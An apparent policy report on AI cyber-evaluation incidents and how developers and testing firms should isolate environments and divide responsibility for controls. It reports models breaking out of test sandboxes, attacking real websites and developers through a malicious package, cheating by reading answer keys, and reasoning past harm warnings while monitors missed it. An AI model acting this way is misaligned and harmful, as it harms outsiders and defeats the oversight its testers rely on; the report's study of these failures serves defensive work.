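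GPT-5.6 Sol used the token to check whether a machine inside the range was contacting GitHub, and it registered accounts with outside internet services. Also without authorization, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet and loaded it with code meant to attack software on the range, but the setup failed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that agents in four Mythos 5 runs had independently exposed attack tools to the internet in a similar way, so models from more than one company have taken this shortcut.

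AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the outcome depended partly on luck. A member of the public became suspicious of the code and ran it in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent control of that environment. If they had run it on an ordinary computer, the agent would have controlled that computer. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on the vigilance of people who had never agreed to take part in a test.

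AISI attributes the agents' behaviour to their persistence, the difficulty of the task and, in a number of runs, an error in the prompt that led the agent to believe no solution existed within the intended scope. Some agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed, so the error does not explain every case. AISI has since added checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. An evaluator should make the same checks before lowering any safeguard, because an impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to look for solutions outside the intended scope.

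### A risk accepted for earlier models

The agents had internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. AISI had accepted the risk of such access for earlier models, and says it was too slow to reconsider it.

AISI already knew how to apply tighter controls, since it says it used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The Hacker News reports that work on restricting agents to a list of approved domains had been waiting since April because AISI prioritized building harder ranges. The network controls on the ranges stayed the same while the tests became more demanding and the models more capable.

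AISI's own publications contained several reasons to reconsider which safeguards to lower. In March, it introduced a benchmark for whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April, an agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. In May, AISI reported that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends in cyber capability. On 21 July, four days before the runs with open internet access began, it announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

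None of these findings involved an agent deceiving strangers, and AISI writes that it did not anticipate the extent or severity of what happened. AISI could not fairly have been expected to predict the fake identities, but a finding that models cheat in every cyber evaluation is a good reason to ask what they could reach if they cheated in the next one. If its approval of internet access had expired with each new model, AISI would not have needed to foresee any particular attack.

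The day after AISI's disclosure, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers. He is right that no technical barrier prevented them, but his description goes a little too far, since the other five models ran without a recorded incident.

### Realism against containment

The case for live internet access is that real attackers use it to look up vulnerabilities, download tools and gather information about their targets. A model that cannot do these things during a test may fail at a task it could complete for a criminal, and the evaluator will then understate the risk. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is "at times critical" because threat scenarios are less realistic without it, which undercuts the purpose of testing before release.

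The argument is sound but incomplete. Test settings do affect scores. AISI found, for example, that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability. But neither AISI's incident report nor Irregular's post gives a figure for how much a closed network lowers a model's score, so readers cannot tell how far a closed test would have underestimated the model. A small underestimate would hardly justify exposing the public to an attack, but a test that missed a model's ability to run a whole campaign could lead a developer to release that model with weak safeguards.

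Live access can also make a measurement worse. In AISI's test, agents in three runs used a token from another run, so their results no longer reflected only what each agent could do by itself. An agent with a search engine may also find a published solution. The internet changes from day to day, which makes it hard to repeat a test under the same conditions. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluating more of a system adds more sources of variance to the final result.

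The Mythos 5 agent behind the supply-chain attack seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise, even though it was on a real network and reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably genuine. AISI cannot say with certainty what the agent believed. If it didn't think the developers were real, AISI took on all the downsides of live access without learning how the model acts when it knows that people are real.

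Evaluators can measure some of the behaviour seen on the open network without giving models access to it. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, conducted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than its predecessors in simulations, where there was no live target to harm. A defender of live access could reply that AISI knew to build such simulations only because of what had happened in July, and that the next unexpected behaviour may also appear first on a real network. A simulation can contain only what its designers thought to include. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about behaviour outside the test's specific settings. This is especially true of simulations.

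That objection supports occasional, carefully limited live access, but not open access as the normal setting, because most tests measure known skills and the people at risk have no say. Incident rates also differ greatly between the two approaches. Irregular, whose environment was supposed to be closed, reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At AISI the figure was about 1 in 12. The two organisations tested different tasks and counted different things, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, a gap that wide suggests that giving an agent internet access as one of its tools makes the agent far more likely to use that access on outsiders.

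### Where the four organisations stand

AISI now requires staff to actively justify internet access, which used to be the default. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute decided to carry out future evaluations without internet access, but AISI describes a narrower aim, which is to have fine-grained controls that preserve the realism a test needs. By October it had also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority.

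Irregular gives realism more weight, but the disagreement is limited because it defends only controlled access, and only for some tests, which AISI's new rule would allow. Irregular also thinks the field urgently needs to discuss common standards for internet access before deployment, and it plans a white paper on the subject.

OpenAI has not said whether outside evaluators should normally have internet access. In August it promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies higher-risk evaluations and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Assessing these requests would give OpenAI a part in a decision that AISI had been able to make largely alone, since AISI controlled both the classifiers and the network.

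Anthropic described the test conditions as "deliberately permissive" and unrepresentative of its production models, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The company also noted that the prompts had placed no specific restrictions on how the agents used the internet. These points are true and should reassure ordinary customers, but they offer little reassurance to evaluators, who work under exactly these conditions.

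By October Anthropic was treating the model's conduct as a problem in its own right. In a comment in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), it said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents. The alarm in July came from AISI's general security monitoring, three days after the test began. Anthropic may well be right about its internal systems, but a control that works inside the developer's company is useful to a partner only if it covers the partner's runs.

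### Who approves, and for how long

The people who design an evaluation should not be the only ones who approve lowering its safeguards. They want a demanding, realistic test, and open internet access helps them build one, but the harm from a failure falls on others. AISI's postponed work on approved domains shows how easily building the next, harder range can take priority over safeguards. *Securing AI testing environments* is written mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests and answer for their risks, such as chief information security officers. These leaders can refuse a setting that the test team wants.

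When a model is handed to an outside evaluator, the developer should also approve which safeguards are lowered. The developer knows the most about how the model behaves without them, while the evaluator knows what the environment exposes. Neither can judge the combination alone, so the developer should ask about the evaluator's network before it agrees to turn classifiers off.

No senior official could examine every run, because Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a release and usually has about 48 to 72 hours to do it. The approval can instead cover a configuration, meaning a particular model with particular safeguards, tools and network permissions. Runs that match the configuration can go ahead, and any other run needs a new decision. This works only if somebody writes the configuration down. SC Media compares the record to those that software companies keep of their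 releases, listing which version ran, under what settings, who approved it and what changed. Investigators will want the same facts after a failure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR recommends that an investigation establish, among other things, which safeguards were active.

The approval should end automatically when there is a new model. The strongest evidence is follow-up work that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic had several models continue the July run from a particular point in its transcript. Mythos 5 launched the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

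The replays start from a point that the original agent had already reached and the other models might never have reached themselves, so the 83 per cent is not the chance that Mythos 5 will attack a stranger in a fresh test. The experiment does show that models can respond very differently to the same situation. One model's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence for approving another, and AISI had put seven models through the exercise with the same open connection.

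An approver also cannot assume that newer models will be safer. GPT-6 Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulations. A more capable model can do more damage with the same permissions, even if it is no more likely to misuse them.

A new range, new tools, wider network access, or a finding such as the one AISI published on 21 July should also reopen the decision. A fixed expiry date would prompt a review even if slow changes had gone unnoticed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices that developers and others use to manage risk, and an approval with no end date can easily become outdated in the same way.

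AISI's part of the October work is relevant to what counts as a compensating control. Its researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what the agent had done so far, then either let the model continue or asked whether going ahead would cause harm. Repeatedly editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. It also tended to conclude wrongly that real targets were simulated, and never made the opposite mistake. The Indian Express reports that AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it continue with the task.

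Accurate information about who would suffer did not work as a control on this model. If an evaluator gives a model internet access, relying on it to recognise real people does not replace the restriction that was lifted. The finding comes from one model in reconstructions of one incident, though AISI has also seen other models attempt unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and a response plan from the outset, because detection after the fact will not be enough. For approval, the compensating controls therefore have to be working before the classifiers are turned off.

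In August AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, whose scope was still under discussion. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October contains no such review. The October findings come from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model, and each has an interest in how the blame is divided between the test's design and the model.

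## Agreeing who is responsible for each control

Developers and evaluators can avoid much of the argument over blame by writing down, before a test begins, who is responsible for each control. IT buyers and suppliers already do something similar. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber supply chain risk management* calls for suppliers and customers to share a written model of each party's security responsibilities. An AI evaluation needs more detail than that, because the model under test may find any gap between the developer's work and the evaluator's.

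### Turning a list into an agreement

For each control, the two sides have to agree who is responsible for it, what evidence shows that it works, who may change it, and who can stop a run if the control fails.

Each control's owner should be a named role at one company, held by someone who can operate the control directly. For example, a developer cannot own a firewall on the evaluator's machines. If each company operates part of a control, the agreement should list the parts as two separate entries, because under joint ownership each company can easily assume that the other is checking the control.

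Good evidence that a control works is a result that would have been different if the control had failed. A failed attempt to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox is evidence that the sandbox has no internet access, while a clause stating this is not. Evidence also goes out of date. Irregular points out that a test can become unsafe without anyone changing it, for example when a stranger registers a domain that matches the name of a fictional target.

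Either company should be able to stop a run by itself, but both should have to agree to restart it. A needless stop delays their testing by a few hours, whereas most of the harm from stopping too late falls on people outside the two companies.

Suppose a developer gives a testing firm API access to an unreleased model with its cyber classifiers turned off. Over three days, the firm will carry out 2,000 capture-the-flag runs on its own machines, in a sandbox with no internet access. The table shows one way to divide the work. Each company has a duty officer on call whenever agents are running.

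| Control | Owner | Evidence that it works | Who may change it | Who can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Evaluator's infrastructure lead | Attempts to reach outside addresses from the sandbox fail before each batch of runs | Evaluator's security chief, with the developer's written consent | Either duty officer |
| Credentials: keys to the model | Developer's access manager | Keys expire daily, work only for this test and do not appear inside the sandbox | Developer's access manager | Developer's duty officer, by revoking the keys |
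| Credentials: accounts used in the test | Evaluator's infrastructure lead | A list gives each account's purpose and expiry date; none works on a real service | Evaluator's security chief | Either duty officer |
| Prompt | Evaluator's test lead | Both companies hold the same approved text; a person has solved the task by the intended route | Evaluator's test lead, with the developer's approval | Either duty officer |
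| Monitoring | Evaluator's duty officer | The monitor catches a planted out-of-scope action and ends that run | Evaluator's security chief, after telling the developer | The monitor, automatically; either duty officer |
| Log retention: network traffic and tool calls | Evaluator's records manager | Staff can reconstruct a sample run; agents cannot edit the logs | Both companies together; minimum 12 months | Evaluator's duty officer, if logging fails |
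| Log retention: model reasoning and API requests | Developer's records manager | Staff can retrieve the full reasoning for a sample run | Both companies together; minimum 12 months | Developer's duty officer, if logging fails |
| Notification | Evaluator's incident lead | A practice call at night reaches the developer within an hour | Senior executives of both companies | Either company's incident lead |
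| Clean-up | Evaluator's infrastructure lead | A list of everything the agents created matches the network logs; old keys no longer work | Evaluator's security chief, with the developer's consent | Developer's access manager, who issues no new keys until clean-up is complete |

The entry for model keys follows published advice. Anthropic wants partners to keep API keys outside the test environment, and *Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. The Australian guidance also recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures, which would show whether the people in the last column can carry out the tasks assigned to them.

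The logs have two owners because neither company sees everything. In AISI's July test, the institute received only summaries of the models' reasoning through the developers' APIs. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, AISI cautioned that such summaries may be less faithful than the reasoning itself. The retention period is long because failures can stay hidden for months. The earliest incident at Irregular dated from April, and Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. By then, a company that kept logs for 90 days would have lost those from the first three weeks of April.

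Notification needs its own deadline because a partner can contain an incident quickly and still be slow to warn the developer. AISI detected its incident on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but OpenAI says AISI did not notify the company until 3 August. Six days may be reasonable for a full account, but a developer needs a first warning much sooner so that it can check its other partners' tests.

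The entries also depend on one another. Suppose a task fails on the second day because a software package is missing. An engineer at the testing firm could fix this in a minute by opening the network, but the table gives the engineer no authority to do so. The security chief would have to ask the developer, and the two would probably decide to copy the package into the sandbox instead. If they opened a route to one download site, the earlier isolation test would no longer count as evidence. The firm would have to repeat the test, give the monitor the new limits and revise the prompt before the next batch.

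### What changed after the summer

On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had asked every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply whenever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally. It resumed external cyber evaluations with the practices in place, which suggests a partner must accept them to get access.

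The practices cover network isolation, checks before a run, scope, monitoring and API key storage. They leave out log retention, notification and clean-up, which are in the table above. Under the practices, the isolated configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", but they don't specify who should verify it. This duty most needs an assigned owner, because Irregular's network stayed open for months without either company knowing.

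One of the practices is for evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its actions, but a partner that receives only summaries of the reasoning cannot do this fully. An agreement based on the practices should therefore require the developer either to give the partner the full reasoning or to monitor it for them.

The practices are loose as contractual terms. Anthropic describes no inspection and no penalty for a partner that ignores them, and it qualifies some of them with "ideally", so a breach of those would be hard to prove. Outsiders cannot tell whether the signed agreements are stricter than the public post.

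OpenAI's plans cover more subjects but contain fewer rules. In August, OpenAI promised to review outside testing, including its scope, isolation, credential handling, monitoring and stop conditions. It also promised clearer processes for notification and escalation (deciding who must hear about a problem, and when), which Anthropic's practices lack. The announcement lists these as topics to be decided and does not say what a partner must do about any of them.

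Irregular's plan to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers comes closest to a responsibility table. The company also wants to revalidate evaluations more systematically before each run, and it says organisations should share forensic evidence, such as transcripts, under a framework they set up in advance. That is sensible, because after an incident each side has legal and commercial reasons to withhold material it might have agreed to share beforehand.

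### Efforts to write a common standard

An evaluator with several customers would find it easier to follow one set of rules than a different set for each. In August, Irregular promised a white paper on best practices, and OpenAI said it would take part, but Irregular does not appear to have published it by mid-November 2026. OpenAI also promised to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers, but no such group seems to have produced a joint standard.

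Government agencies have been quicker. NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices on 16 October, and the Australian guidance followed on 12 November. The American practices, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, fill the main gaps in Anthropic's. The three agencies call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, notice to anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, and clean-up that includes revoking credentials and rebuilding damaged environments. They also say an organisation should start or resume runs only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk.

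These practices need more work before two companies can use them as a contract. For instance, the definition of a control incident refers to limits set by "the operator". In the tests at Irregular, Anthropic supplied the model and Irregular built the environment, so either company could have claimed that the other was the operator. Companies can prevent this by naming the operator for each control in their agreement.

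MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its core guidance on incident response and convene a task group on monitoring and containing agents. In Britain, AISI wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures, such as how much capability it unlocks and how easily an attacker could find it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. The ratings could help a developer decide how urgently to repair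 a classifier, but they do not cover how an evaluator should contain a model whose classifiers are off.

### What weakens an agreement

Short deadlines, such as Irregular's usual 48 to 72 hours, make even a good agreement hard to follow. Anthropic's practices would add a check of the network, a check that each task is solvable, and a supervised attempt by the model to escape the sandbox. Anthropic says partners should ideally do the escape testing at length. A firm that has to do all this in the same 48 hours will be tempted to reuse earlier results.

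The two companies could do most of the checking before the model arrives by approving a standard environment and then testing only what has changed. The escape attempt has to wait until the model arrives, because it uses the new model. To allow for this, the agreement can count the deadline from when the developer accepts the evidence, so that a failed check delays the results instead of reducing the time for further checks.

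Another weakness arises when one evaluator serves rival developers. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names both OpenAI and Anthropic as users of its evaluation suite. A fault in a shared environment exposes every customer, and repairing it protects them all. Each customer therefore needs to know quickly what happened in the others' tests, but the evaluator owes all of them confidentiality.

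The summer's events show how this can affect disclosure. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, while OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Irregular may have needed the time to work out which customers' runs the fault had affected, so these dates do not show that it was slow. But Irregular acknowledges that it held back its public report until all the relevant customers had commented. Every customer's agreement should therefore let the evaluator warn other customers about a faulty environment immediately, without identifying the model or its developer.

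The most serious weakness is that often nobody checks whether the parties keep their promises. Anthropic concedes that its large security effort in the spring overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. With so little review, it could not have known whether its partners were following any agreement.

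Evaluators are also poorly placed to enforce terms against developers. NPR reports that, without uniform rules, outside evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and face potential conflicts of interest with them. An evaluator that stops a run or admits its own mistake may delay the developer's release and lose the next contract. An agreement can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing payment for runs that the evaluator stops for safety reasons.

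Software can check some of the promises in an agreement before a partner gets access. A developer could withhold the keys to a model with its classifiers turned off until the evaluator sends a fresh result from the network test, and the keys could expire at the end of the batch. The developer would still have to trust the evaluator to run the test honestly, so occasional inspections would remain useful. Anthropic is building a similar control to prevent its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules allow.

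### Binding duties and voluntary promises

A practice that a developer describes only on its website may not be legally binding. Once the practice is in a signed access agreement, either party can sue the other for breaking it. People who are not parties to the agreement usually cannot sue under it.

European law comes closest to a binding duty to test. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The expectation that outsiders do some of the testing comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the Act itself. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that decline must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. These duties fall on the developer, so an evaluator takes on a share of them only through a contract.

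The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is about outside assessment of a company's safety practices, and a company could keep it in full without settling who closes the network during a test.

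Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the US government also wants developers to submit their most powerful models for cyber assessment 30 days before release, under a framework whose details it does not plan to publish. Critics object to the secrecy. The column argues that government evaluators are still learning how to assess these models and have little to hide, and that some knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities should stay private anyway. Even so, private agreements cannot use a secret framework as a template.

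Britain may introduce a binding duty to report serious AI incidents and near misses. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create this duty. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* notes that many details are still undecided, and the scheme's success will depend on which organisations it covers. If it covers only developers, an incident at a testing firm would fall under the duty only after the firm had reported it to its customer under contract.

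State laws may add duties for developers in the United States. An agreement should therefore list the laws that apply to each party and name the person who will make each required report. Otherwise the two companies may repeat the mistake they made with the network, and each assume the other has told the authorities.

### Who is liable when a test harms a stranger

A developer and an evaluator can divide costs between themselves, but they cannot sign away a stranger's claims.

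Computer-misuse law fits these cases poorly. Lowenstein Sandler thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and state laws on computer trespass may be relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. But the federal law's main hacking offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 likewise requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised.

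Anthropic and Irregular meant the models to attack a simulated company, so a prosecutor would probably struggle to show that any employee intended a real break-in, and could not charge the model. AISI knowingly connected its agents to the internet but authorised attacks only on the simulated networks. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case against staff who learned that an agent was inside a real company's systems and let it continue. Being able to stop a run therefore protects the evaluator's employees as well as the public.

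Breach of a website's terms may be easier to establish. Lowenstein Sandler says it may be "the most immediate legal hook" in AISI's case, because GitHub reportedly confirmed a violation of its terms. But an agent had opened the account, so a court might first have to decide whether AISI had accepted those terms.

To claim negligence, the injured party generally has to show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused its loss. It does not have to show intent. Such a claim could name both the evaluator, which ran the network, and the developer, which supplied a model without classifiers. After the summer of 2026, both would find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

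Courts need some measure of reasonable care, and voluntary practices could become that measure. National Law Review expects courts to use the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA this way, although the document containing them says it is not legal guidance. This is a lawyer's prediction, which courts don't have to accept. If they do, a company that skipped a voluntary check would have to explain why. A responsibility table would also become evidence, which would support an owner who can produce the test results but count against one who signed for a control and never checked it.

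National Law Review advises companies to review their contract terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Third parties can still sue the protected party, which then depends on the other party's ability to pay. A small testing firm may be unable to cover a large developer's losses, so the developer should ask about the firm's insurance before relying on the promise.

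Cooperation and confidentiality can conflict after an incident. The American practices call for sharing timelines and transcripts with incident responders at the affected organisations. But National Law Review also suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, which can keep the findings out of court. The agreement can reconcile the two by stating that logs and transcripts always go to the affected organisations and that only the lawyers' analysis stays private.

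## Isolating the test environment and checking it before each run

Whoever signs off on network isolation still has to check that the network is closed. In the cyber tests that Irregular built for several AI developers, nobody checked until July 2026. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the test machines had a live connection. Each company assumed the machines were isolated, and the mistake lasted for months.

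### What happened at Irregular

All four of Anthropic's known incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular built. Anthropic disclosed three in July and added a fourth in September, after finding it in transcripts that its first search had missed. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, about three months before the incident that had seemed to be the first. The four incidents involved seven runs, and in each run the agent actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

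In the best-documented case, one of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a fictional medium-sized company get into the company's production database. Irregular says it typically checks that a fictional name does not belong to an existing company or website, but here the check missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. The model stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it went to the real domain and reached a live website because the network was open. The site lacked several common security practices, so most leading models could break into it easily.

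Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the site in four runs after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. It took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. OpenAI reports a similar case, in which one of its models exploited a basic vulnerability in a real website whose domain matched the fictional name. The model then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

Meta has published much less. According to The Indian Express, the company said that its models had breached another organisation during Irregular's testing, in an incident similar to those other companies had reported. Robinson (2026), who compared the summer's disclosures for a legal technology publication, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. He notes that Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered the victim's internal systems.

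The matching name explains only some of the break-ins. The table lists what led each model outside the test environment and which check, other than a network test, might have revealed the danger beforehand.

| Model | What drew it outside | What it reached | Another check that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task | Third-party systems | Confirming that an agent can end the task |
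| Claude Opus 4.7 | Trouble reaching the target; a real domain with the fictional company's name | A real company's production database | Comparing names with live domains |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fictional setup instructions that named a Python package nobody had published | 15 systems that installed its malicious package, and one security company's infrastructure | Comparing package names with public registries |
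| Anthropic's internal research model | It could not reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | One company's internet-facing application | Confirming that the target responds |
| An OpenAI model | A real domain with the fictional target's name | A real website | Comparing names with live domains |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not disclosed | An unnamed company | Unknown |

Trying to open one outside web page from the test machines would have exposed the problem in every case where the connection was already open, regardless of why the model later used it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

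### Two accounts of the cause

Anthropic and Irregular agree that the internet connection was a mistake, but they describe its extent differently. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario" and treats the other developers' disclosures as reflecting the same underlying problem. Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

Disabling the faulty scenario, as Irregular did, removes the danger only if the fault was confined to that scenario. If the fault was in network settings that several scenarios shared, the others were exposed too. Anthropic's account suggests the shared settings were at fault, and the January incident strengthens that reading. Irregular's post, written before Anthropic disclosed that incident, acknowledges that most of the issues Irregular found came from internet access controls, but it does not identify which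 setting was wrong.

The error is easier to understand given that Irregular varies the parameters between experiments and uses controlled internet access in some tests. When an evaluator's environments are sometimes supposed to be online, somebody can leave the internet setting wrong, which can't happen if the environment never has a route to the internet.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning and recklessness also contributed. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, takes a similar view in The Indian Express's report, saying that his company made an error and the models then compounded it by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Neither view weakens the case for isolation. A more careful model might have stopped at the first real website, but a closed network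 would have kept even a careless model from reaching that site, unless the model found a flaw to exploit.

### Three other ways onto the internet

In several other tests that summer, models also reached places they should not have, for different reasons. AISI, for example, had deliberately allowed internet access.

In a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the allowlist (the addresses the sandbox could contact) was too broad. Robinson reports that Frontier Security, the American firm running the test, intended the list for package maintenance, but it also allowed access to GitHub. The model copied the benchmark's repository and read the answer key.

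The models in OpenAI's ExploitGym environment had no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that fetches and stores software packages for other machines, and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face and retrieved the answers to the evaluation.

A simple connection test would have revealed Irregular's mistake, but AISI would have learned nothing new from one. Frontier Security's sandbox would have passed unless someone happened to try GitHub, and OpenAI's would have passed because the route did not exist until the models created it. Evaluators therefore also have to review deliberate permissions, consider what an agent could do with each allowlisted address, and harden the software the agent is allowed to contact.

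### Why a rare failure is likely over thousands of runs

Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations sounds low, but the company runs thousands of simulations before a release.

If each run has the same probability *p* of an escape, and the runs do not affect one another, the chance that *n* runs all stay inside is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one escape is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 39 per cent over 5,000 runs, 50 per cent over 7,000 and 63 per cent over 10,000.

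In its first review, Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 5,000 runs would still have about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one escape.

These figures are rough because the runs are not fully independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario and attacked the same company. When failures cluster like this, a batch is less likely to contain an escape than the formula suggests, but a batch that contains one is more likely to contain several. Irregular's rate is also an upper limit, so the 39 per cent figure is more useful for showing how risk grows with the number of runs than as a forecast.

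A trial without an escape is weak evidence that the test environment is isolated. If escapes happen in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a trial of 100 runs would have none about 99 per cent of the time, even with the network open. The behaviour also usually appeared late, often hundreds of turns into a simulation, so a short trial would be even less likely to catch it. Trying to open an outside web page from the test environment takes far less effort and would reveal the connection at once.

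### Several layers, one assumption

The safeguards between the Claude models and the public all depended on a closed network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation, the targets were fictional, and Anthropic reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. A fictional name that matches a real domain is harmless if the model can't reach that domain, and reviewing only a sample is tolerable if nothing in the test is real. Turning off the classifiers also made sense only if the network was closed. Once the network was open, all of these arrangements failed together, and the prompt made things worse by giving the model false information.

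When several safeguards depend on the same condition, checking that condition does more good than adding another safeguard that depends on it. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails independently 1 time in 100. All three will fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that all three also fail whenever the network is open, which happens 1 time in 100. The chance that they all fail together is now slightly above 1 in 100, and a fourth safeguard with the same dependence hardly changes it. A network test that catches 99 out of 100 open connections reduces the chance to about 1 in 10,000.

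A monitor can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. When Anthropic ran new monitors over the old transcripts, the ones that read the model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated. A monitor that checked whether the destination addresses were real would not have depended on that conclusion.

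Layered controls work better when each layer fails for a different reason. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the documentation for its evaluation software, Hawk, describes two overlapping rules that isolate sandboxes from the surrounding cloud infrastructure. One rule covers everything in the parts of the system set aside for sandboxes, whatever its label. The other covers anything labelled as a test environment, wherever it runs. A sandbox would be left without either rule only if someone got both its location and its label wrong.

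### Closing the environment

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three axes. Tooling covers which tools a model may use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from breaking out of the sandbox into the machine that runs it. Network isolation controls what the model can contact. The evaluator chooses a level for each axis, and AISI intends the technical lead and the senior person responsible for the risk to make that choice together, case by case.

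Strong isolation on one axis does not make up for weak isolation on another. In AISI's July test, virtual machines kept the agents out of the institute's other systems, but the open network let them reach strangers. When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure. An evaluator with that concern will put most of its effort into protecting its own machines, which may leave the public exposed.

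The safest network default is to block all outbound traffic and allow only what the test needs. A careless or forgotten setting then stops the test from working instead of connecting it to the internet. Sandboxes from E2B, a commercial provider, have outbound internet access unless the customer turns it off, while Hawk's sandboxes start with none. If an evaluator moves a task between two such systems and leaves the network setting blank, the task could have internet access in one but not the other.

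Hawk also lets the evaluator, rather than the task's author, decide whether a task gets internet access. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, a task's own configuration can grant it internet access at the "standard" level, but at the "strict" level only the settings for the whole group of evaluations can. If those settings allow no internet access, Hawk refuses to start a task whose configuration requests it. If they allow only particular sites, Hawk ignores any others on the task's own list. This suits work with outside partners, where the person who wrote a task may work for a different company from the person who approved its network.

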